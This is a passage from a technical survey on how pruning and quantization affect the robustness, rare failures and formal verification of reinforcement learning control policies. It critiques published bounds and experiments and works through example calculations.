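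1. The gap is at most α times the largest change that the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities. This step comes from the 2020 paper on the SA-MDP.
2. The change in the probabilities is at most c times the change in the network's output.
3. The change in the output is at most L times the change in the observation, which is at most ε.
4. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase L.

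Together these give

gap ≤ α · c · L · ε

where

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

R_max is the largest absolute reward possible in one step. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, c is 1/(σ√(2π)), which is larger when σ is smaller because a narrower curve overlaps less with a shifted copy of itself.

L is a product with one factor per layer. Each factor is the smaller of two numbers. One is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The other is the square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum, using absolute values. Both depend only on the sizes of the weights, not their signs, so removing a weight can only lower them or leave them unchanged. (The usual activation functions do not amplify changes, so they add nothing to the product.)

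### Why a lower bound on the gap does not mean more robustness

The theorem guarantees only that an upper bound on the gap falls. The gap itself can still rise because L does not account for cancellation between positive and negative weights.

Consider a network with one input s and two ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Both input weights are 1, and the output weights are 10 and −9. For positive s, the output is

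10s − 9s = s

so a change in the observation shifts the action by the same amount. Pruning the −9 leaves an output of 10s, and the same change now shifts the action ten times as far. With Hopper's budget of 0.075, the largest shift rises from 0.075 to 0.75.

| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer's factor | √2 = 1.41 | √2 = 1.41 |
| Output layer's factor | √(10² + 9²) = 13.5 | 10 |
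| L | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| True slope | 1 | 10 |

The theorem holds, since 10 is less than 14.1, but the policy has become far more sensitive. Magnitude pruning would cause the same increase if it ranked the weights within the output layer, because it would remove −9, the smaller of the two in magnitude.

Pedley and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. Their appendix gives a second, tighter bound based on the local slope, which is how sharply the output changes around a particular observation, and they note that pruning need not lower this bound. In the example, the local slope rises from 1 to 10. An engineer can learn more by measuring the local slope at many observations before and after pruning than by computing L.

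The bound is also far too large to guarantee anything about a real policy. Pedley and colleagues' experiments use a discount factor of 0.99 and a σ of 0.1, so α is about 19,800 times R_max and c is about 4. With Hopper's budget, the bound is

19,800 · 3.99 · 0.075 · R_max · L ≈ 5,900 · R_max · L

The gap can never exceed 200 · R_max, because discounted returns always lie between −100 · R_max and 100 · R_max. The bound is therefore uninformative unless L is below about 0.034, which is implausible for a working policy. Even a 256-by-256 layer that only rotates its input, and so does not amplify changes, contributes a factor of about 14 to L for a typical rotation.

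The budget in the proof also limits the overall length of the change, while the budget in the experiments limits each entry separately. A Hopper observation has 11 entries, so changing each by 0.075 gives a total length of about 0.25. The bound for the actual attacks is therefore more than three times as large as the bound for a total length of 0.075.

### Less sensitive policies can be less robust

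Even a genuine fall in sensitivity does not guarantee robustness in a closed loop. In the control-loop example, the controller's action changes by k times any error in the observation, so k is its sensitivity. Let an adversary make x look smaller than it is by ε at every step. The controller then corrects too little:

x′ = 1.2x − k(x − ε)

The system settles at x = kε/(k − 0.2), which is 3ε from the target when k = 0.30 and 21ε when k = 0.21. Pruning has lowered the policy's sensitivity by 30%, but the attack now pushes the system seven times as far from the target because the weaker controller also recovers more slowly from each error.

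Results from policies trained for smoothness are consistent with this. State-adversarial (SA) regularization penalizes a policy when a nearby observation would change its action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that on Hopper, even with a heavier penalty, agents were not as robust as those trained against a learned adversary. At the heaviest setting, the clean return dropped to 1,436, less than half that of an ordinary PPO agent.

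A policy with all its weights pruned ignores its observations, so false observations cannot change its return, but it also cannot walk. Tests should therefore compare returns under attack directly, as well as the gap between returns with and without an attack. A policy with a return of 1,500 without an attack and 1,400 under attack has a smaller gap than one with returns of 3,000 and 2,000, but its return is lower in both conditions.

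### Splitting the loss under attack into three parts

Pedley and colleagues address this trade-off with a second result. It measures regret, the difference between the return of a reference policy, such as the best possible one, and the return of the policy under test. The regret of a pruned policy under attack is the sum of three differences:

(reference − original) + (original − pruned) + (pruned − pruned under attack)

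Suppose the reference policy earns 3,500, the original 3,200, the pruned policy 3,100, and the pruned policy under attack 1,500. The regret is 2,000, which is the sum of three parts. The first, 300, reflects the quality of the original training. The second, 100, is the clean return lost to pruning. The third, 1,600, is the gap from the earlier theorem.

The paper leaves the first part as it is and replaces the other two with upper bounds:

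regret under attack ≤ clean regret of the original + α · c · P · ‖Δθ‖ + α · c · L′ · ε

Here ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the weight change, and L′ is the value of L after pruning. P is the policy's average sensitivity to its weights along the straight path from the original weights to the pruned ones. As pruning continues, ‖Δθ‖ grows and L′ shrinks, which suggests that some intermediate sparsity is best.

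The formula explains why a particular sparsity might minimize regret, but it can't be used to find that sparsity. Its last two terms are upper limits with the same multiplier, about 79,000 times R_max, so the sparsity that minimizes their sum may be far from the one that minimizes the actual regret. The three measured differences are more useful because an engineer can obtain the last two from ordinary tests, without a reference policy, and see whether a compressed policy loses more from compression or from the disturbance.

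### Pruned PPO policies under attack

Pedley and colleagues tested their prediction on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah with five seeds. They trained PPO agents for 50 million steps, pruned both the actor and the critic on a cubic schedule after the first quarter of training, and ran the four attacks listed above on the policies. The baseline was an unpruned agent trained with SA regularization, so it already had some protection.

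They report that pruning, at the best sparsity, raised the robust return to 1.1 to 1.6 times the baseline with little or no loss of clean return. On Hopper, the gains were largest against the MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks (several hundred points) and smaller and less consistent against the value-guided attack. Pruning also helped Hopper agents trained without SA regularization, so it does not merely duplicate that penalty's effect. Updating the set of pruned weights every 10 to 20 steps gave steadier results than updating it at every step.

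These gains do not follow directly from the theorem, which compares a frozen network with the same network after pruning. Here, training continued between pruning steps and could enlarge the remaining weights. Pedley and colleagues note this and expect robustness to rise unevenly.

The table shows their results for all four pruning methods. The straight-through variant of magnitude pruning keeps updating removed weights so they can re-enter the network. Saliency pruning uses gradients to estimate which weights matter least. Each cell lists, in order, the best sparsity, the average robust return at that sparsity, and the robust return of the worst seed. Both returns are multiples of the baseline.

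| Task | Best range in the text | Magnitude | Straight-through variant | Random | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30–50% | 30%: 1.26 / 0.92 | 90%: 1.22 / 0.83 | 90%: 1.33 / 1.06 | 85%: 1.28 / 0.96 |
| Walker2d | 30–50% | 70%: 1.24 / 0.53 | 70%: 0.90 / 0.22 | 30%: 1.37 / 1.11 | 30%: 1.13 / 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah | 50–70% | 90%: 1.23 / 1.00 | 50%: 1.28 / 1.00 | 85%: 1.35 / 0.91 | 85%: 1.26 / 1.11 |

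The text and the table give different sweet spots. Only four of the twelve best sparsities in the table fall within the ranges given in the text. According to the text, robustness on Walker2d collapses beyond 50% sparsity, but in the table the best level for magnitude pruning is 70%. An engineer trying to reproduce the result would not know which sparsity to choose.

The reported gains are probably too high as well, because Pedley and colleagues chose each sparsity level after seeing the results. They defined the sweet spot as the level with the highest average of clean and robust return, then reported the returns at that level. Their tables include at least seven levels. If seven levels were equally good and each measured average varied independently with a standard error of 10%, the highest-scoring one would look about 14% better than it really was.

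The worst seeds are more worrying. On Walker2d, the worst seed earned 0.53 times the baseline with magnitude pruning and 0.22 times with the straight-through variant. Seven of the twelve worst-seed results are below the baseline, even though they use the best sparsity for each attack, which favours pruning. Pedley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gains do not depend on lucky seeds. If their baseline is an average over seeds, the worst pruned seed would often fall somewhat below it even if pruning had no effect, which could explain a ratio of 0.92 but is unlikely to explain 0.22.

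Random pruning had the highest average robust return on all three tasks. This fits poorly with the explanation based on the three-part bound, which favours magnitude pruning because it changes the weights least. With five seeds, the differences between methods may be due to chance, but even then the data would not support a preference for magnitude pruning.

The experiments suggest that moderate pruning during training may preserve or improve robustness to false observations on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The Walker2d results show that a single pruned policy can still perform much worse than the average. None of the reported results use the learned adversary, so true worst-case returns may be lower than those reported for both pruned and unpruned policies.

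### Low-bit policies with noisy sensors

The main evidence for quantization comes from a noise test by Kresse and Lampert. They tested the smallest policies that matched FP32, which had 2- or 3-bit weights, by adding independent Gaussian noise to every entry of the normalized observation. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. At each level, ten trained policies played ten episodes each. At the higher noise levels, the quantized policies matched or beat the FP32 ones on all five tasks.

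Kresse and Lampert suggest that rounding the observation is responsible. Small noise often leaves a reading in the same rounding interval, so the policy's input doesn't change. When noise pushes a reading into the next interval, the input jumps by a full step. A policy trained with these jumps has to learn to act sensibly on both sides of them.

The second half of this explanation probably matters more, because rounding alone does not reduce noise on average. Suppose a 3-bit input covers readings from about −3 to 3 standard deviations, so each step is 0.75. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves only about 11% of readings into another interval, but it changes each of those readings by 0.75. The average size of the change is 0.08, the same as without rounding. The root-mean-square change rises from 0.10 to about 0.24, because rounding replaces many small errors with a few large ones.

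If this is right, the benefit comes from training with coarse inputs and may not appear in a policy quantized only after training. There should also be little benefit on HalfCheetah, because the selected policy for that task has 8-bit inputs. Over the same range, each step would be only 0.023, far smaller than the noise.

Kresse and Lampert present their explanation as a hypothesis, and their comparison does not rule out others. Most of the selected policies were also narrower than the FP32 ones, and a small network may respond less sharply to its input at any precision. Quantizing the input also clips extreme readings, which limits the largest errors. Training FP32 policies of the same width, with and without clipped inputs, would help separate these effects.

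The noise was also independent at every step, so errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The result therefore doesn't show whether low-bit policies can handle a miscalibrated sensor that always reads too low, or an adversarial attack. There seem to be no published adversarial tests of policies with quantized weights.

### Limiting information instead of weights

In some research, a "compressed policy" is one that takes limited information from its observations. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) compresses policies in this sense, without reducing the number of weights or their precision.

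An encoder network turns each observation into an internal summary z, and the policy chooses its action from z. A second network predicts z from the previous summary and action. The agent pays for whatever the prediction missed:

adjusted reward = reward − λ · [log φ(z) − log m(z)]

where φ(z) is the probability that the encoder gives to z after receiving the observation, m(z) is the probability that the prediction gave it beforehand, and λ is the price of a bit. With base-2 logarithms, a value of z with a probability of 0.5 under the encoder and 0.25 under the prediction costs one bit. If the prediction also gave it 0.5, it costs nothing.

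The agent can save bits by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. In a driving simulation, policies with a low information limit overtook fewer cars and stayed farther from the car ahead.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested these policies under several disturbances. As a growing share of observations went missing on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the policies lost less return than the alternatives because they could continue from their own predictions. On Ant, policies that used fewer bits did better when an adversary changed the observations. They also stayed upright under small adversarial pushes that turned over agents using 3 bits or more per observation, and they performed better with heavier bodies and lower friction. The main drawback is that such policies often get lower returns in the undisturbed environment.

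These results do not show that giving a policy's weights fewer bits makes it robust. One of the Walker2d policies used 0.3 bits of information per observation and had a return of 3,562. Kresse and Lampert's selected Walker2d policy has 2-bit weights, but it receives 17 readings of 3 bits each, or up to 51 bits per step. Coarse input rounding does limit information, which gives some indirect support to their explanation. Pruning hidden weights sets no such limit unless it disconnects inputs, and neither rounding nor pruning rewards the agent for avoiding unpredictable situations.

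### Testing under changed dynamics

There also seem to be no published tests of pruned or quantized reinforcement learning policies under changed mass or friction. Pedley and colleagues' theory does not cover these changes, because they assume that the physics stays the same. An engineer who expects a robot to carry loads or walk on slippery floors would need to run these tests themselves.

The closest evidence comes from a much larger kind of policy and is discouraging. *SPAR* reports tests of its pruned camera-based robot policies with new camera positions, lighting, sensor noise, object layouts and robot starting positions. One pruned and retrained policy nearly matched the original on the standard tasks, but under disturbance it succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the original. The smallest policy succeeded only 56.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning after pruning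 recovered part of the loss, raising the five pruned policies' success rates under disturbance by 5.5 to 9.4 percentage points. The same training raised the unpruned policy's rate by only 0.5 points.

A useful way to test changes in dynamics is to increase the disturbance gradually until the original policy fails, and check whether the compressed one fails earlier. In the control-loop example, the system settles as long as the uncontrolled growth per step stays below k, so the original tolerates growth of up to 30% and the version with k = 0.21 up to 21%. Both work at the normal growth of 20%. For a walking robot, the engineer could raise the body mass and lower the friction in separate tests, each in steps of 10%, then make both changes at once.

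In a paired comparison under disturbance, the original and compressed policies must face the same noise and the same starting states. In adversarial tests, both must also face the same number of attack attempts, because the lowest return from a hundred attacks will usually be lower than the lowest from ten, even if the policies are equally robust. The engineer should then rerun the strongest attack on each policy from new starting states, because the low return that identified it as the strongest was partly due to chance.

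If a quantized policy has static activation ranges, the engineer should also count clipped activations at each level of disturbance. A sharp rise means the policy needs recalibrating on disturbed episodes.

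## Checking for rare failures and broken safety properties

The rare falls of the earlier walking policy lowered its mean return by only 1%, and a rare failure can even leave the mean unchanged. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points in every episode and never hits anything. After compression it cuts corners, so it earns 102 points in 98% of episodes, but in the other 2% it hits something and earns only 2. Its mean return is

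0.98 × 102 + 0.02 × 2 = 100

exactly as before. Comparing mean returns would reveal nothing even after a million episodes, because the time saved in most of them makes up for the collisions.

### How many failure-free episodes are enough

If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, independently of one another, the probability that n episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, n must be so large that a policy with a 1% failure rate would get through without a failure at most 5% of the time:

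0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in less than 1% of episodes takes 299 test episodes without a failure. For a small failure limit p, the number is about 3/p, so a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. Allowing one failure raises the number for the 1% limit to 473, and the engineer has to choose that plan before testing.

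A policy that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If ten compressed versions each fail in 1% of episodes, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The version selected this way needs to be tested again on new episodes.

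The calculation also assumes that the starting states are typical of those the robot will meet in use, so a thousand episodes on dry floors are little evidence of how it will perform on wet ones.

### Failures that simulation rarely finds

Some failures are too rare for this kind of test. ACAS Xu gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Its designers proposed replacing a large table of rules with 45 small neural networks, which take a thousandth of the space. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch averaged about 17 near-collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. A test of 299 encounters would miss even the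 same-altitude near-collisions 99.7% of the time.

Bak and Tran found such failures within about a minute by working backwards. They divided the near-collision states into small cells and calculated which states one second earlier could have led to each cell. They kept only the states in which the networks would have given the command needed to reach that cell, and repeated this until they reached a valid starting state or had no states left. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of an intruder's path when the networks turned it back.

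To make the search finite, they rounded the aircraft's state before it entered the networks, leaving the weights in floating point. They then replayed each failure without rounding to confirm it. They proved that the rounded system was safe for one range of high speeds, but the proof does not cover the system without rounding. They did not run the search on the table of rules, so it is unclear whether compression caused the failures or the table already had them.

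### Repairing a pruned policy

Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) pruned a CartPole policy to 95% sparsity in *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*. The pruned policy still met the required average reward of 195, but a search for violations of limits on the cart's position and momentum and on the pole's angle found 37 failures. Such a search can also guide a repair.

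For each failure, they looked for the last state from which the original policy would still have finished safely. They compared the original and pruned policies' actions in that state and used gradients to find the weights that most affected the difference. They then restored a growing share of those weights to their original values until all 37 failures disappeared. The repaired policy was 94.6% sparse, so the repair restored 0.4% of the weights. The final policies were much denser on harder tasks, with 39% sparsity on Lunar Lander and 42% on Bipedal Walker.

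The repair covers only the failures that the search found. Restoring weights also changes the policy in other states, so an engineer should run a new search afterwards. Gangopadhyay and colleagues left formal verification to future work. Their method PRUVER combines pruning with verification. Gross and Spieker (2024) write in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that it focuses on reachability, meaning whether the policy can get into particular states.

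### Calculating the exact probability of a failure

If the engineer has a complete model of a small environment, probabilistic model checking can replace sampling. The model must list the possible next states for every state and action, with their probabilities. The check then has five steps:

1. Run the policy on the starting state to get its action.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, along with its probability.
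3. Repeat for each added state until no new ones appear.
4. Calculate the probability of the failure. Because the policy has fixed the action in every state, the result is a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities.
5. Prune the policy, build the chain again from the start, and compare the two probabilities.

Consider a robot in an icy corridor. From the centre, it moves forward and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 or slides to the edge with probability 0.1. At the edge, the original policy steers back, which returns the robot to the centre with probability 0.95 and makes it crash with probability 0.05. If c and e are the probabilities of eventually crashing from the centre and the edge, then

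c = 0.1e

e = 0.95c + 0.05

which gives c = 0.0055. Now suppose that pruning changes the action at the edge to moving forward, which reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and ends in a crash with probability 0.2. Then e = 0.2 and c = 0.02, so the crash probability has risen from 0.55% to 2%. An unpaired simulation test would need about 940 episodes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

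The engineer has to rebuild the chain in step 5 because the pruned policy may reach states that the original never enters. Including only reachable states keeps the chain much smaller than the full model.

For policies that sample their actions, Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also weight each transition by the probability of the action. If a policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to state B with probability 0.2, that route adds 0.06 to the chance of reaching B. In a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber, a PPO policy had no chance of a collision if it always took its most likely action, but was certain to collide eventually if it sampled. The check should use the same rule for choosing actions as the deployed policy. Policies that sample also take longer to check because they can reach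 more states. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, sampling raised the number of states from 625 to 15,625 and the checking time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes.

### VERINTER on five small environments

VERINTER, the method in Gross and Spieker's pruning paper, uses the Storm model checker to run this before-and-after check on DQN policies. In one experiment, Gross and Spieker removed a single input by setting all its first-layer weights to zero. The table gives the probability of meeting each safety condition.

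| Environment | Condition | Removed input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Completes two jobs | Passenger's x position | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | Crosses the road | One pixel | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | Does not fall | One pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Avoidance | No collision | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock Market | No bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |

In Avoidance, the probability of a collision rose from 32% to 75%. The other results changed little or not at all. The zeros for Crazy Climber probably refer to the chance of falling, since this policy avoids falls according to the text. Only one input was removed per environment, so the table shows that the effect can be measured, but not how often pruning makes policies unsafe.

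Gross and Spieker also pruned individual weights in the Taxi policy. Removing the smallest first-layer weights preserved safety up to higher levels of pruning than removing random ones, and no layer was consistently the most sensitive. Pruning about 42% of the first layer slightly increased the probability of completing two jobs. The unpruned policy reportedly completed them every time, so the increase may have been a partial recovery from a drop at lighter pruning.

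This method needs only the policy's actions, so the size of the network does not limit it. However, the environment must have a manageable number of separate states and actions, which excludes the MuJoCo tasks unless an engineer first simplifies them. The policy must also have no memory, so that the current state alone determines its action or action probabilities. The result is exact only for the model of the environment. If a real floor is icier than the modelled one, for example, the real crash probability will be higher.

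Gross and Spieker tested only pruning, but the same check should work for a quantized policy. The engineer can run the integer version that the device will use and build the chain from its actions.

### Why a proof for the FP32 policy does not cover the integer one

Other verification methods analyse the network's calculations instead of running it on every state. They can prove, for example, that a policy brakes for every observation in a given region. Because rounding changes the network, a proof for the original does not apply to the rounded version.

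Suppose a policy brakes if its score for braking is higher than its score for driving on. Each score is a weighted sum of two sensor readings. The weights are 0.37 and 0.37 for braking, and 0.43 and 0.24 for driving on. When both sensors give the same positive reading s, the FP32 scores are 0.74s and 0.67s, so the policy always brakes. The table shows the scores after rounding with the range of 2.0 from the earlier example.

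| Precision | Braking | Driving on | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.74s | 0.67s | Yes |
| 8 bits | 0.734s | 0.672s | Yes |
| 4 bits | 0.75s | 0.625s | Yes |
| 3 bits | 0.50s | 0.75s | No |
| 2 bits | 1.00s | 0.50s | Yes |

For every positive reading, the property holds in FP32, fails at 3 bits and holds again at 2 bits, so a successful check at one precision does not guarantee the property at lower or higher precisions. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* that real networks' robustness to adversarial attacks also does not consistently rise or fall with precision. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, also compared how an inverted pendulum controller behaved at different precisions.

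An FP32 proof can still be useful if it leaves a margin. In the example, braking wins by 0.07s, and 8-bit rounding shifts the score difference by only about 0.008s. For a whole network, the engineer would need a second proof that the FP32 and integer outputs never differ by more than the margin.

Even proofs about FP32 networks often ignore rounding. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that most verification tools analyse an ideal network with unlimited precision. They cite Jia and Rinard, who successfully attacked the floating-point version of a network that a verifier had certified as robust.

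### Verifying the integer network itself

Integer networks are harder to verify than networks with unlimited precision. An unlimited-precision ReLU network consists of linear pieces, which suit standard optimization methods, but rounding breaks these pieces into a huge number of flat steps. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying integer networks is PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than the unlimited-precision problem. Their proof uses numbers with enormous bit widths, so it doesn't rule out verifying 8-bit policies. They also made an existing verification method up to a thousand times faster, although they tested it on classifier benchmarks. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) describes a tool that models the exact rounding scheme of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Engineers should check that a verifier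 uses the same rounding and clipping rules as the device.

Policies with few inputs can be checked more simply. Jia and Rinard (*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, 2021) round the inputs first and then run the network on every possible combination. If these runs use the device's own software, the results include all of its rounding. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs and the bits per input. Kresse and Lampert's selected Walker2d policy has 17 inputs of 3 bits, or 2⁵¹ combinations, which would take 26 days to check at a billion per second. Their Hopper policy has 11 inputs of 6 bits, which would take more than 2,000 years at the same rate.

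Compression can also make verification easier, because verification tools handle small networks better. *MAGNets* (Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) distils a large policy into several small networks that existing verifiers can check. But a proof about a network's outputs does not show that a robot is safe. Engineers must also combine the proof with a model of the physics, as Bak and Tran did for aircraft.

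### Bit errors in memory

A verified policy can still fail if the device's memory corrupts its weights. In the earlier 8-bit example, a weight of 0.37 becomes the integer 47, or 00101111 in binary. Flipping the last bit gives 46, which changes the weight to 0.359. Flipping the first bit, which counts as −128, gives −81 and changes the weight to −0.63. Integer formats limit the harm from a single flip, whereas in FP32, flipping the highest exponent bit would turn 0.37 into about 10³⁸.

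In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), Wan, Anwar and colleagues injected errors into navigation policies. In a grid world, an error that lasted a single step had a negligible effect because the agent could correct its mistake, while an error that stayed in memory affected every decision. Of three 16-bit formats tested on a simulated drone, the one with the narrowest range was the most resilient because a flipped bit could not change a weight as much. This is a reason to avoid a quantization range wider than the weights need.

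They also tested a safeguard that adds less than 3% to the running time. The device records the normal range of values in each layer, adds a 10% margin, and skips calculations with values outside it. This doubled the grid-world success rate under errors and increased the drone's flight distance by 39%. The safeguard cannot detect a wrong value that stays within the range, such as the −0.63 above if other weights in the layer go down to −0.80.

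Engineers may deliberately accept bit errors, because running a chip at a lower voltage saves energy but makes its memory less reliable. Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) studied this with an 8-bit DQN policy for a simulated drone. Their method, BERRY, randomly flips bits during training and updates the weights using gradients from both the clean and the corrupted network. The table gives average success rates over 500 error patterns.

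| Bits with errors | Standard training | BERRY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

With standard training, errors in one bit per thousand lowered success by 19 percentage points, a larger drop than 8-bit rounding caused in any of Lam and colleagues' drone policies. BERRY reduced the drop to about 4 points. It also let the processor run at a voltage that used 3.43 times less energy than its normal 1 volt, while success fell by less than 1%. Only part of that saving depends on tolerating errors, because energy use falls with the square of the voltage, and lowering the voltage to the error-free limit would already have cut energy use about twofold.

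The averages also hide differences between chips. Low-voltage errors stay in the same memory locations, and those locations differ from chip to chip. One drone may therefore fly normally while another with the same policy keeps crashing. Engineers who plan to run a policy at low voltage should test it on each chip, or at least report results for the worst error patterns as well as the average.

Formal methods have begun to cover bit errors too. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) checks whether flipped bits can change a network's output, but only for classifiers. It also assumes that the device converts stored integers back to floating point before calculating, so its guarantees would not automatically apply to a policy that runs in integer arithmetic.

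## What carries over from classifiers and imitation-trained robots

Most research on compressed networks is about image classifiers, and a growing share is about robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. These results apply to a reinforcement learning policy only if the cause of the damage from compression is present there too. The three kinds of network differ in two main ways.

| | Output affects the next input | Learns from rewards | Typical number of weights |
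|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | No | Tens of millions |
| Imitation-trained robot policy | Yes | No | Up to 8 billion |
| Reinforcement learning policy | Yes | Yes | About 70,000 for Hopper |

Comparing classifiers with imitation-trained robots does not isolate the effect of the closed loop, and comparing those robots with reinforcement learning policies does not isolate the effect of learning from rewards, because the networks also differ greatly in size. Experiments that change one factor within a single setting are therefore better evidence than comparisons between fields.

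### Errors that average accuracy hides

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each compression setting and examined each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images whose usual label changed |
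|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A test at the 5% level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 58 classes flagged at 16 bits are close to noise. The last column counts the images, out of 50,000, whose most common label differed between the compressed and uncompressed networks. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes a network, so most of the 2,019 images counted at 16 bits probably reflect differences between training runs. Rounding to 8 bits added few more. Pruning at 90% sparsity had a much larger effect, although accuracy fell by only 4 points.

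The affected images were already hard for uncompressed networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected images required telling apart similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression does the most harm on rare and unusual inputs.

The inputs a policy rarely sees may include the stumbles it most needs to recover from. An engineer can apply the method to a policy by grouping test episodes by terrain, load or starting position and comparing the loss in performance in each group, allowing for chance differences.

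### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

*Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) measured the highest sparsity at which a network's accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the unpruned network's on the same images. On ordinary photographs, this limit was about 98% for both VGG16 and a wide ResNet. On images altered by noise, blur or simulated weather, the average limit fell to 80.9% for VGG16 but only to 95.7% for the ResNet. VGG16 needed nearly ten times as many weights to stay within the same margin on altered images as on ordinary ones. For another network, some kinds of noise lowered the limit almost to zero.

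Retraining with altered images restored much of the lost sparsity, but the test images were altered in the same general ways as the training images. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against any pruning if the input could change unexpectedly. The practical lesson for policies is to choose the sparsity by testing under the disturbances expected in use, and to include those disturbances in retraining.

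Quantization did less damage in Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*. They trained networks on product photographs of office objects and tested them on webcam and camera photographs of the same kinds of object. The table gives the change in ResNet-50's accuracy in percentage points.

| Compression | Product photographs | Webcam and camera photographs |
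|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights and activations | −2.9 | −1.8 |
| Pruning about half the weights | −2.1 | −13.0 |
| Distillation into a network half the size | +0.4 | −12.6 |

The 8-bit network would have ranked last in a test on product photographs alone. Across five networks, 8-bit rounding lowered scores on the unfamiliar photographs by an average of 1.2 points.

Shen and colleagues also got better results by starting from a small network. Pruned to 4.5 million weights, ResNet-18 averaged 66% on unfamiliar photographs, while the much larger ResNet-152 averaged 20%. But ResNet-152 lost 92% of its weights and had at most a few thousand images for retraining. The finding may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because agents can gather more experience while they are pruned, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues got their best scores from pruned wide networks.

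### Gradient masking

In Shen and colleagues' adversarial tests, a gradient-based attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 88.6% to zero, while the 8-bit version kept 87.9%. This apparent robustness is probably due to gradient masking. Rounding blocks the gradients that the attack needs, as in the attacks on policies described earlier.

The results support this explanation. The 8-bit ResNet-18 scored exactly 87.90% under two gradient-based attacks, and its score did not change when either attack was made ten times stronger. The 8-bit ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate under attack than on clean images. Shen and colleagues also note that their quantization software does not support the backward calculations that produce gradients.

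Quantization did not consistently help against a gradient-free attack that adds black and white pixels, when the attack worked. At the heavier setting, the 8-bit versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were 13 and 16 percentage points more accurate than the originals, but the 8-bit versions of the other three networks were less accurate. For ResNet-152, quantization reduced accuracy from 65% to 59%.

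An engineer can check an attack on a quantized policy by raising the attack's perturbation budget until the false observations bear no relation to the true ones. If the return still does not fall, the attack has probably failed, unless the policy barely uses its observations.

Pruning does not block gradients in this way, but the evidence on pruned classifiers is also mixed. Liebenwein and colleagues list two studies where adversarial robustness stayed the same or improved and three where it fell. The amount of pruning may explain part of the disagreement. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the lightest pruning improved robustness for four of the five networks, but heavier pruning often reduced it. Under strong attacks, ResNet-50 averaged 22% before pruning, 32% after losing a tenth of its weights and 6% after losing four fifths. Pedley and colleagues claim that pruning never makes a policy less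 robust, but the same claim about classifiers would be false.

### Pruned robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually build one by adapting a large language model and training it on demonstrations. Most studies of VLA compression use LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs four groups of tasks called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

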